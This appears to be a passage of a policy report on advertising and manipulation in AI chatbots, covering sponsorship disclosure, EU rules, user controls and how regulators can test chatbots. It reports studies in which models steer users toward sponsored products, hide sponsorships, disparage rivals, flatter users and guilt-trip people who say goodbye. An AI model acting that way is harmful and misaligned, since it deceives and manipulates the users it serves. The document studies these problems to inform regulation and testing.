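| Standing instructions | The operator | Yes, word for word | Users can see whose side the chatbot is on; regulators can look for orders to mislead |
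| Uncertainty | The company, partly, from accuracy tests | Only roughly | Users can check before acting; regulators can compare confident wording with measured accuracy |

A company can record what went into an answer much more easily than it can say what difference each input made. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities, for the same user and the same conversation:

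influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it).

Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain washing machine in 60 of 100 runs when the manufacturer pays a commission, and in 35 of 100 when it does not. The commission raises the recommendation rate by 25 percentage points, but no one could detect this from a single answer. A company that promises advertisers do not affect its chatbot's answers is claiming that this difference is zero, and outsiders can rarely run both versions to check.

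Personal details can also affect answers without the user knowing. In the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested they were well off, and to 48.6% of users who seemed poorer. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 74% and 27%. The models inferred wealth from the request, but a job title saved in memory could plausibly have the same effect. A user who learned that the chatbot had taken her job into account could ask it to answer again without that information.

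Uncertainty is the hardest of the six to disclose well. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer does not help users tell a good answer from a bad one. Naming a specific gap is more useful, as in "I found no independent test of this machine's reliability", and the company can check that statement against its search logs.

### Why the chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

When a user asks a chatbot why it recommended something, the model produces its explanation the same way it produced the recommendation, by predicting suitable words. It has no record of the original calculation to look up. It may mention price and good reviews because explanations of purchases usually do, whether or not those factors determined the recommendation.

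Wu and colleagues' results on wealth show the difficulty. A model could give a well-paid user a sensible reason for recommending an expensive flight, such as its departure time, and that reason might be true. Someone could detect the influence of her apparent wealth only by comparing many answers to different users.

A model can report more reliably on text it has received, including its instructions, the pages it retrieved and its notes about the user, but it may still leave something out. When Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a sponsored flight that the customer had not asked for, it did not mention the sponsorship 98% of the time, although it was among the models that favoured sponsors least in the main test. Operators can also instruct a model to hide its aims, as Salvi and colleagues did in their book experiment.

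Some of the facts that should be disclosed are not available to the model. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, ChatGPT by default cannot see the ads displayed with its answers. Users who want to ask about an ad have to share it with the chatbot through a menu. Disclosures about payment should therefore come from the company's billing and advertising systems, which can add a label automatically, rather than from the model.

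### How advertising in chatbots works now

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Only adults on the Free plan or Go, a cheap subscription, see them. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features.

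Ads in ChatGPT normally appear below the answer, separated from it by a visible gap and labeled "sponsored". OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready. The company says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers.

Advertisers on ChatGPT supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their products may be relevant. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what a user wants over several messages and helps run an auction among advertisers. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system can also draw on past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads. Switching it off stops this, but the system still chooses ads based on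 the current conversation. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. It accepts no political ads, though some health and financial companies can advertise if they meet its criteria. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not users' chats.

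OpenAI's descriptions of how ChatGPT chooses ads have changed. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several ads were available, users would first see the one most relevant to their chat. The help page now also lists advertisers' bids as a factor. The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that advertisers can have the system aim for purchases or other results, not only views or clicks. The February announcement may have been incomplete, or the system may have changed since then, but outsiders cannot tell which without a public record of changes.

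They cannot easily check the health limit either. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) names WeightWatchers as an advertiser. Its ads would breach the limit if they appeared beside a conversation about someone's eating disorder, but not beside recipes. A regulator would need to know which conversations WeightWatchers had asked for and where OpenAI had placed the ads.

Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compared their official documents as of May 2026.

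| Product | What the company disclosed about ads and shopping |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the AI summary, and inside it in some markets |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use the chats to choose ads on its other services |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products directly, and sellers cannot pay to appear in related products |
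| Claude | No ads, and no unrequested product placements |

The same paper found no documented product that auctions space inside the answer's own sentences, although researchers have designed several such auctions.

OpenAI has since moved a little closer to the conversational selling in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which users who click on an ad can chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI labels this chat as advertising and keeps it separate from the user's earlier conversation and from ChatGPT's own answers. Someone who has clicked on a shoe company's ad has a good idea why the agent recommends its shoes. But the label would not stop the agent from describing rival shoes with unfair caveats, the tactic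 that best predicted sponsored choices in the book experiment.

### Do people notice and understand the labels?

In that experiment, only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias. Those who did identified the books it had promoted with 80.1% accuracy. This suggests that most people mainly need something to alert them to the steering.

More than half of the people who saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book. The chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. A disclosure rule should forbid this. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, people who had seen labels were about as likely as people who had not to lose interest in the book they had chosen, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

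Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, which quoted the chatbot's instructions, worked better. People who saw it argued back more, rated the chatbot as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The estimated effect on persuasion went in the same direction for all 60 policy issues. Salvi and colleagues had told people that the chatbot would promote some books, but not how. This difference in wording may explain the different results, although people may also be more suspicious of political campaigns than of bookshops. A shopping experiment that displayed the full instructions would help settle this.

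Neither experiment tested the card that ChatGPT shows below an answer. A separate card is probably easier to recognise than a promotion within the answer. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. That is only weak evidence that people understand the labels, because users who mistook an ad for ChatGPT's advice would also have little reason to dismiss it. A better test would be to ask users, just after an answer, which parts of the screen somebody had paid for.

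### Existing rules on paid and ranked answers

In the United States, rules on advertising labels rest mainly on the ban on deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, an ad can be deceptive if reasonable consumers would not recognise it as an ad, even if its claims about the product are true. This covers "native advertising", which imitates the articles or posts around it. Wu and colleagues point out that the FTC has applied similar reasoning to rankings that look objective but depend on payment. A chatbot that recommended a flight because of an undisclosed commission would fit that description well.

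The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists search results that do not clearly disclose paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. The Directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so the order and emphasis in a chatbot's answer should count as ranking. A service that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must also explain its main ranking parameters and their relative importance, in a place users can reach directly from the results. The proposed Digital Fairness Act may change these details.

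The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 separately requires general search engines to publish their main ranking parameters in plain language and explain whether websites can pay to influence their position. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation.

These duties suit a system that ranks products by price, ratings and delivery time. A chatbot company can describe how its search system finds pages, but no comparable list of factors explains how the model chooses among them. An honest description would therefore have to include any standing instructions that favour particular sellers, sources or products.

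Rules on political advertising offer a third model. A 2024 EU regulation requires political ads to carry a label, name their sponsor and, if they use personal data, explain the main targeting parameters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern chatbots, but they think a similar approach would suit persuasive chatbots if the disclosures were binding and open to audit. Otherwise a campaign could publish a harmless version of its chatbot's instructions.

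None of these rules covers every kind of slant. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* recommends disclosure for paid influence, competition law for cases where a company favours its own products, and better security against outsiders who manipulate the answer without the company's help.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. It was the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) gives an average of about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function.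 The additional duties begin in January 2027. (Euronews gives the end of November, but the company has four months to comply.)

ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT does not always search the web when people talk to it. They argue that the ordinary chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. They think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, including the effect on publishers. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data on these questions. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

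Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a very large service that uses a recommender system (one that selects or orders information for users) to offer a version that does not rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, argues that shaping answers with saved memories should count as profiling. Letting users switch memory off might then be enough to comply. But even with memory off, a user may reveal her job, health and politics in one long conversation, and it is unclear whether the chatbot may use these details in later answers.

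Article 39 requires a public archive of ads that includes the main parameters advertisers used to reach particular groups. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to state that these parameters include the context hints. OpenAI could object that the hints describe conversations, not groups of people. If that objection succeeded, the archive would contain little information about targeting in Europe, where ads are targeted mainly by the current conversation. Publishing the hints would show whether a company had asked for its ads to appear beside people describing their symptoms or a troubled marriage. Regulators would also need placement data to see where the ads ran, because OpenAI treats the hints as guidance for matching.

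The designation also leaves gaps. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces, its rule on labelling ads in real time and its general duty to explain recommender systems apply to online platforms, which are a separate category from search engines. Unless the Commission or a court finds that part of ChatGPT is also a platform, it will be unclear whether those three rules apply, and the "sponsored" label will depend mainly on consumer law.

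### One shopping answer in four layers

Suppose a surgeon asks a general-purpose chatbot for a reliable washing machine. It recommends a $900 machine and briefly mentions a $550 one. The chatbot's company earns a commission only on the first. The model also received a saved note about her job, and its main source was the manufacturer's website. If the answer included all these facts, she might not read any of them. The company could divide them into four layers of disclosure.

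| Layer | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| In the reply | The commission, the cheaper machine that also meets her needs, the use of her job, and the lack of an independent reliability test |
| On request | A comparison of the machines considered, links to the pages used, the saved note with a delete button, and any instruction about which products to favour |
| In a public document | How the system finds and ranks products, whether payment can affect this, the standing commercial instructions, the ad archive, and a dated list of changes |
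| To the regulator only | The full system prompt, contracts and commission rates, logs, and the results of asking the same question with and without the commission and the job |

A chatbot should disclose a fact if it could change the user's decision and the user could not have guessed it. For a shopper choosing between two machines, two sentences would be enough: "We earn a commission on the $900 machine, and I took your job into account. The $550 machine also meets your needs, and I found no independent reliability test of either." The company's software should insert the statements about the commission and the use of remembered information from its records, since the model might leave them out.

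A comparison table might help a shopper more than an explanation of how the chatbot put its answer together. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table reduced sponsored recommendations to zero in the two OpenAI models they tested. Few shoppers will think to ask for one, so a company could display the table automatically for expensive purchases.

The public document is for journalists, researchers and competitors, who have more time than a shopper to notice changes in the chatbot's instructions. Only the regulator's layer can show how much the commission affected the chatbot's answers. It is also the only layer that should contain other people's conversations, and the company should remove names from them wherever it can.

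This arrangement implements one part of the advice on financial harm in the CDT report by Joshi and colleagues. They want companies to clearly label paid and sponsored content, including recommendations, so labeling the ad below the answer would not be enough if the company also earns money from the answer itself.

The second recommendation is that companies disclose the limits of each price tier at the start. This matters particularly for companion chatbots, because someone who learns after two months that she must pay to keep her companion's memory is in a weaker position than someone who learned it on the first day. A regulator could require the company to list, before the first conversation, which features cost money and what happens to them if the user stops paying.

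The third is to avoid using emotional attachment to drive purchases. Disclosure cannot achieve that, so the practice needs a ban. A "paid" label under "Please upgrade so that we can stay together" would be accurate, but the message would still exploit the user's attachment.

### When the assistant does the buying

Someone who asks a chatbot what to buy can at least read the answer before paying, but some assistants now make purchases themselves. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, and Meta has a rival agent called Muse. A user who tells such an agent to replace her broken washing machine may see only a receipt.

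Wu and colleagues tested a related case where the customer had already named the airline she wanted. Every model suggested a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 always did. The customer could refuse the suggestion, but an agent with permission to spend her money could buy from a sponsor without asking. The experiment does not show that Dots or Muse do this, since it used simulated customers and instructions that favoured sponsors.

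For purchases of this kind, the screen where the user approves the order should show any payment the company receives from the seller, the full price, and at least one alternative from a seller that did not pay. If the user lets the agent buy without approval, she should be able to exclude sponsored sellers in advance, and she should get a receipt with the same information while she can still cancel.

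### Overload, trade secrets and gaming

The most practical objection is that nobody will read all these disclosures, and that each routine disclaimer makes users more likely to ignore the next warning. This is a good reason to keep the first layer very short, and to omit it when there is nothing to disclose, such as when a user asks for the boiling point of water. It is a weaker reason to drop the other layers, because one journalist who reads the public document can inform thousands of users.

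Companies will also say that their instructions and ranking methods are trade secrets. The Platform-to-Business Regulation offers a reasonable compromise, since it requires search engines to explain their main ranking parameters but not to reveal their algorithms. Companies can give commission rates and the full system prompt to the regulator in confidence. Trade secrecy should not cover the existence of a payment, which users need to know about to judge the advice, or an instruction to hide a product's drawbacks.

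Gaming is harder to prevent if a company reveals exactly what its system rewards, because sellers will rewrite their pages to match. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites research in which sellers could shift the choices of AI shopping agents by changing their product descriptions. The 2019 regulation allows search engines to withhold details that would, with reasonable certainty, let sellers harm consumers by manipulating the results.

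But secrecy offers little protection, because a seller can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and keep whichever wording gets the best result. Companies can safely say that their systems give weight to independent tests and return rates, since these are harder to fake than a product description. Showing the sources also helps. If the praise for the $900 machine comes entirely from its manufacturer, the surgeon can see that and look for another opinion.

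## What control should users have over exit, time, memory and personality?

Chatbot users' autonomy depends largely on four controls: leaving, limiting their time, managing what the chatbot remembers, and choosing how it talks to them. For example, a shopper who learns that a chatbot used a saved note about her job can act on this only if the product lets her delete the note. In the CDT report, Joshi and colleagues ask developers for a version of each control, but a company can provide any of them in a form that barely works.

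| Control | What a user should be able to do | How a company could provide it in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | End a chat by saying goodbye, and delete the account and its history | Bury deletion in a menu, or attach a penalty to it |
| Time | See how long they have spent chatting, and set a limit | Show a break reminder with a prominent button for carrying on |
| Memory | See, correct, delete and switch off what the chatbot remembers | Erase all past chats when the user changes one data setting |
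| Personality | Choose a plain mode, and start role-play only on purpose | Restore the old personality at the next update |

### Leaving and deleting

A chatbot should let the conversation end when a user says goodbye, and a ban on pleas and teasers would mostly achieve this. Users who want to leave for good also need to delete their accounts, which Joshi and colleagues want companies to make simple. They object to prompts that make people feel guilty and to penalties, such as telling users that they can never open another account with the same email address.

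Deleting data is harder when a chatbot belongs to a larger company. When someone deletes their data from one Google product, Google keeps some information about their use of its services until they delete their whole Google Account. Meta can train its chatbot on information from people's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Joshi and colleagues see little way to avoid this without deleting those accounts.

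Deletion can also be too easy. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who switched off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work when the system deleted the entire chat history. Users should be able to stop a company from using their chats without erasing them, so the two choices need separate buttons. A short recovery period would protect people who press the wrong button, but anyone who wants immediate erasure should be able to have it.

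### Why defaults matter more than options

Most people keep default settings. Employers use this tendency to raise participation in retirement savings plans by enrolling staff automatically and letting them opt out. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, although both groups had the same options.

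A memory switch that is on by default will therefore change little for most users. ChatGPT saves chats by default, and chatbot companies commonly have permission to train on chats unless the user objects. Joshi and colleagues want companies to collect only the data the service needs and to ask before using chats for anything else, including personalisation. They also want companies to announce changes to their data practices in plain language and give users time to adjust their settings or delete their data before the changes take effect.

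### A break reminder that is easy to dismiss

The design of a control can defeat its purpose, as ChatGPT's break reminder shows. The button for continuing is prominent, and the other option is labeled "This was helpful", which doesn't tell users that it ends the chat. OpenAI could truthfully say that it reminded people to take breaks, even though the reminder's design favors continuing.

The screenshot in the CDT report comes from OpenAI's announcement of the feature, so it shows the design as first presented. A company can redesign a pop-up in a day, so a regulator should check the live product before acting on the screenshot.

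A prominent "Keep chatting" button may be reasonable, since many people interrupted mid-task will want to continue. A vague label on the exit button is harder to defend. A simple rule would require two buttons of equal size, labelled "End chat" and "Keep chatting", and pressing "End chat" would have to end the chat.

California's 2025 law on social media warnings is more detailed. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it requires a warning after three hours of cumulative use and at least hourly after that. The warning must fill at least 75% of the screen for at least 30 seconds, in black text on a white background. Counting cumulative use on companion apps would also reach people who open them for twenty minutes at a time, whom the reminders in the companion laws can miss. But a warning that blocks the screen for half a minute could be dangerous if the user is in crisis.

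California has since adopted a more flexible rule for children's chatbot controls. SB 1119 bans dark patterns in the safety features and controls it requires, according to the text on GovBuddy, a legislative tracking site (*SB 1119*, 2026). The law defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on autonomy or choice, so a company cannot excuse a design by claiming good intentions. Companies must also test these features with representative groups of children and parents by January 2028, and every two years after that.

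A similar rule for adults could settle the argument about ChatGPT's reminder with a comparison of how many users stop under different button designs. If 30 in 100 users stopped when the buttons were equally prominent, but only 10 in 100 did when "Keep chatting" dominated, the design would have defeated most of the reminder's purpose. Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act could cover such a reminder because buttons are part of an interface.

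### California's limits on time

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher reports that it had broad support, including from OpenAI, whose chatbot he had used. From 1 July 2027, companion chatbots must have these default settings for users under 18:

- no more than one hour in a single continuous session;
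- no more than two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions.

Only a parent can change these defaults, through an account linked to the child's, so a teenager whose parents never link an account keeps them. Companies are to establish a user's age mainly from an age-bracket signal, which the California State Senate describes as protecting privacy. A company that does not determine ages must apply the defaults to everyone, and can change them only for people it actually knows to be adults.

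The limits would affect few people who use chatbots as lightly as the adults in Fang and colleagues' experiment. That may be what legislators intended, since heavy users are the main concern. But the limits apply whatever the child is doing, so if a general-purpose chatbot meets the law's definition of a companion, two hours of chemistry homework will use up the same allowance as two hours of role-play. A child who reaches the limit on one company's app can also switch to another company's.

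Evidence from other products gives some reason to doubt that time limits reduce use. TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal figures that emerged from a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024. California's limit should be stronger, because a child cannot override it alone. But a 2023 study by David Zendle and colleagues found no evidence that heavy play had declined after China legally limited children's gaming, at least in the part of the industry they examined. Neither case involved chatbots, and shorter use would not necessarily mean less harm.

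Other product features can also undermine a time limit. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion. Joshi and colleagues would let users opt out of such features, and they want companies to show people simple summaries of how long, how often and on what topics they chat. A summary could help someone who has lost track of how much time they spend chatting, but it wouldn't remove the reward for logging in the next day.

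Adam's Law states no exception to its time limits for a child in distress. Companies must refer a suicidal child to crisis services, but the law should also have said that the time limits must not cut that conversation off.

The new law also deletes SB 243's requirement that chatbots remind known minors every three hours to take a break. It requires "usage reminders" instead, but doesn't set an interval. The deletion has no delayed date, so it will probably take effect in January 2027, while the new duty starts in July 2027. California may therefore have neither rule for six months.

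The law also restricts deletion. If a company has notified a parent of an imminent threat of self-harm, or knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the chats, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and cannot delete the account during that time. This preserves evidence that a family may need, but a 17-year-old who has recovered will be unable to erase those conversations.

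### What should a chatbot remember?

Control over memory matters most when people confide in a chatbot. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American adults between June and August 2025 who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all described this empathy as a programmed imitation. Most thought a chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them, but they still valued its apparent understanding, kind words and practical help.

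Almost all participants also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had told it about grief or trauma. A few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their data better. Cao and colleagues conclude that reminding users that a chatbot's empathy differs from a person's is unlikely to solve the privacy problem, because people confide in the chatbot without believing it cares.

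Two participants had talked to a chatbot about losing their fathers. One liked that it remembered earlier conversations, because its replies acknowledged what she had been through. The other wanted empathy when he asked about grief, but not when he returned to the same chat for a quick answer. A single setting that turns memory on or off would serve neither of them well, because the first would lose what she valued by turning it off and the second needed a way to keep his grief out of unrelated questions.

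Cao and colleagues therefore propose controls that keep details from one context out of another, and filters for topics a user does not want to see again. Their participants also suggested passwords for private conversations and automatic deletion after a set period. One participant wanted an independent body to confirm that "temporary" chats are really deleted, which users cannot check themselves.

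Adam's Law relies mainly on switching memory off by default. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it allows memory to be on by default if the company has effective safeguards, such as controls that prevent the chatbot from returning to risky topics.

The law's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, so a chatbot could still take account of what a student said yesterday about hurting herself. This handles safety better than New York's twelve-hour limit on personal information does, and legislators who restrict memory should copy the exception.

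### Plain mode and role-play

Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted empathy in personal conversations but little or none when working or looking something up. Some also wanted to choose the kind of support, such as sympathy on one occasion and a balanced opinion on another. One asked for a switch to turn empathy on or off. ChatGPT has since added personality and tone settings that give users some of this control.

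Joshi and colleagues suggest a mode that removes the social and emotional layers entirely, "possibly set as the default". In their summary, they say users should have to opt in to role-play, but in their detailed recommendations they ask only for reminders and an easy way to opt out. Requiring users to opt in is the better rule, and it need not be a burden, since a person who asks a chatbot to play a detective has already opted in. The rule would mainly stop a chatbot from starting a romance that nobody requested.

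A plain default for every product is harder to justify. Someone who installs a companion app has already chosen warmth, and the experiments do not show that a more humanlike chatbot is generally worse for adults. A company could instead ask new users to choose a style, with no option preselected. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, a third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate organs. That was close to the opt-out figure, so the opt-in figure apparently understated how many people were willing to donate.

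Plain mode would not remove flattery, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattery swayed people even when the chatbot wrote in a machine-like style. A setting for "balanced" advice might help, but people in the middle of a quarrel are in a poor position to choose it. One of Cao and colleagues' participants liked having a chatbot agree with her when she was venting, but doubted that it should take her side against her husband. Companies should therefore have to limit sycophancy in every mode.

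### When a company withdraws a model

Even with good settings, users can't control whether a product continues. In early 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which had powered an earlier version of ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to its warm tone and were very distressed. Joshi and colleagues quote one who called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Such accounts show that retiring a model can hurt people, but not how many or for how long.

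Requiring companies to keep old models running would be a mistake, because it could force them to keep offering a model they had good reason to withdraw. Cao and colleagues cite a test of 38 major models in which GPT-4o affirmed claims suggestive of psychosis 68% of the time. The warmth that people missed may have come partly from the same readiness to agree.

Advance notice is a more reasonable demand. Chinese users had about ten days' notice before their companions disappeared, which is very little after a relationship of several years. Two or three months would let people export their conversations, get used to a replacement and cancel a subscription they no longer want. Companies would need an exception for emergencies, such as a model that has begun to encourage self-harm, but they could still explain what happened and direct distressed users to help.

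The law could also prevent companies from profiting from the distress. Joshi and colleagues worry that a company could announce that it is retiring a model and then charge for continued access. Telling a devoted user that she will lose her companion on Friday unless she upgrades exploits her attachment, whereas charging every customer the same published price for an older model is ordinary business.

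Adam's Law may help a little with sudden changes of personality. It requires companies to assess the risks to children, including severe psychological harm, before releasing a "substantially modified" companion chatbot. An update that made a familiar character cold overnight could count as such a modification, but shutting the character down probably would not.

### Will attached users use these controls?

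A person who loves a companion chatbot has little reason to switch off its memory or put it in plain mode. Defaults may not help much either, since someone with a strong preference will find the setting and change it. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed took no steps to protect their privacy in empathetic conversations, although some had raised the risk before the interviewers did. The sample is small and the question was about privacy, so this does not prove that attached users ignore controls over time or personality, but it is a reason to doubt policies that rely on settings alone.

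Rules on a company's behaviour protect users whether or not they find the settings menu. A rule against chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye, for example, protects devoted and casual users alike. Where people want different things, as the two who had lost their fathers did, a setting is better than a uniform rule.

Time limits for adults could combine the two approaches. An adult could choose a limit in the afternoon, when stopping seems easy, and the app would have to enforce it at midnight. He could tighten the limit at once, but a request to loosen it would take effect only the next day. The chatbot would not be allowed to try to talk him out of the limit. This is hardly paternalistic, because he sets the limit himself. It would also help an attached user keep to a decision that he might otherwise abandon in the middle of a conversation.

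## How can a regulator test a chatbot for manipulation?

A rule against pleading with users who say goodbye protects people only if somebody can check whether a chatbot follows it. Websites are fairly easy to check. An inspector can open the cancellation page, count the steps and take a screenshot, and most other visitors will see the same page. A chatbot is harder to check because its replies vary, so it may answer ten goodbyes politely and then try to make the user feel guilty at the eleventh.

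Joshi and colleagues warn that a chatbot's replies may differ across sessions, models and time. JCOTS adds that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a message. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence, and an inspector has to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

Chatbots also keep changing. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, so an inspector who tested ChatGPT once a month could easily have missed it. Every test result needs to include the date, model version and account settings.

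Some harm also builds up over many replies that each look harmless, as Krook warned about the AI Act, so an inspector has to examine long conversations as well as single answers.

### Scripted conversations and simulated users

The simplest method is a scripted conversation. A test of goodbyes could work like this:

1. Write down what counts as a violation, with examples from both sides of the line. "Sleep well" is fine, and "I'll be so lonely without you" is not.
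2. Write several hundred different conversations that end with the user saying goodbye.
3. Run them on the live product through ordinary accounts, without telling the company.
4. Have two people label each reply independently, without knowing which company's chatbot wrote it.
5. Publish the rate of violations with its margin of error.

De Freitas's audit of companion apps worked similarly, but each test conversation had only four exchanges before the farewell. To study longer relationships, an inspector can have a second language model play the user. It might play a recently divorced man who chats every evening and gradually stops mentioning his friends. The inspector can then check whether the chatbot encourages him to see them.

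On a live app, inspectors would need three months to test how a chatbot treats someone who talks to it every evening for three months. A company could give them a test copy with a clock that they can move forward, though the inspectors would have to check that the copy behaved like the real product.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to look for 14 humanlike behaviours. Most of these did not appear in the chatbot's first reply, which is why longer test conversations matter. Simulation can show what a chatbot does over a long period, but not how it affects a person, such as whether it makes them feel guilty or lose sleep.

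### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an inspector says goodbye to an app *n* times and never gets a guilt trip. If the app's true rate of guilt trips is *p*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

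This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The last column below applies it to an imaginary app whose users say goodbye five million times a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Guilt trips a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 75,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50 |

De Freitas found no manipulation in 200 trials of Flourish. Flourish may well never manipulate users, but this result is also compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. Even 300 trials would not reliably catch a rare problem. If the true rate is 0.1%, they have only a 26% chance of finding at least one manipulative reply.

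Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes more work. An inspector needs about 2,300 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate. Software can easily run that many conversations, but people would need a long time to read them.

A language model can screen a chatbot's replies for manipulation first, though it will make mistakes. Suppose the chatbot answers one goodbye in 1,000 with a guilt trip, and the model catches 80% of guilt trips but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. In 100,000 replies to goodbyes, the model would flag 80 of the 100 guilt trips and about 1,000 harmless replies. People therefore need to check the flagged replies before a regulator accuses anyone, and read a sample of the others to see what the model missed.

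The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. Thirty repeats of the same script tend to produce similar replies. A common correction is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of repeats per script and *ρ* measures how alike the replies to one script are, from 0 to 1. With ten scripts, 30 repeats of each and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 300 trials are worth only about 44. The upper bound is then roughly 7%, not 1%. Three hundred different scripts would be a much better test.

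Even a very large test can miss the people most at risk. Suppose a chatbot pleads with users to stay after 20% of goodbyes from those who have confided in it for months, but never pleads with anyone else. If these users account for 5% of all goodbyes, the overall rate is 1%, but an inspector using new accounts would find nothing, however many trials she ran. She could calculate a correct upper bound on the rate for new users and still know very little about established ones. To test for this, she needs simulated long-term users or a random sample of real goodbyes from the company's logs.

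### Experiments on people and company records

A regulator can measure how often a chatbot tries to influence people by counting the replies that do so. Finding out whether it succeeds requires an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot. Regulators could commission such experiments from universities, but the experiments take months and cannot ethically test for serious harm.

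Companies already run A/B tests on their users, often with far more people than a university could recruit. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, explains how such tests can mislead. Small-scale A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

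A regulator that asks a company only for headline results may hear only good news, so it should also ask what the company measured, what its testers said and which experiments it abandoned. Court filings that became public in November 2025 allege that Meta stopped a study after people who left Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed and lonely. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Outsiders could judge that explanation much better if companies had to keep a list of all their experiments on users' wellbeing, including unfinished ones.

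A duty to list their research could discourage companies from studying harm, because they wouldn't have to list studies they never ran. A regulator would therefore need the power to require particular experiments, such as a trial of "I missed you" greetings.

American regulators can already demand some of this information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing a company of breaking the law.

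### What the benchmarks measure

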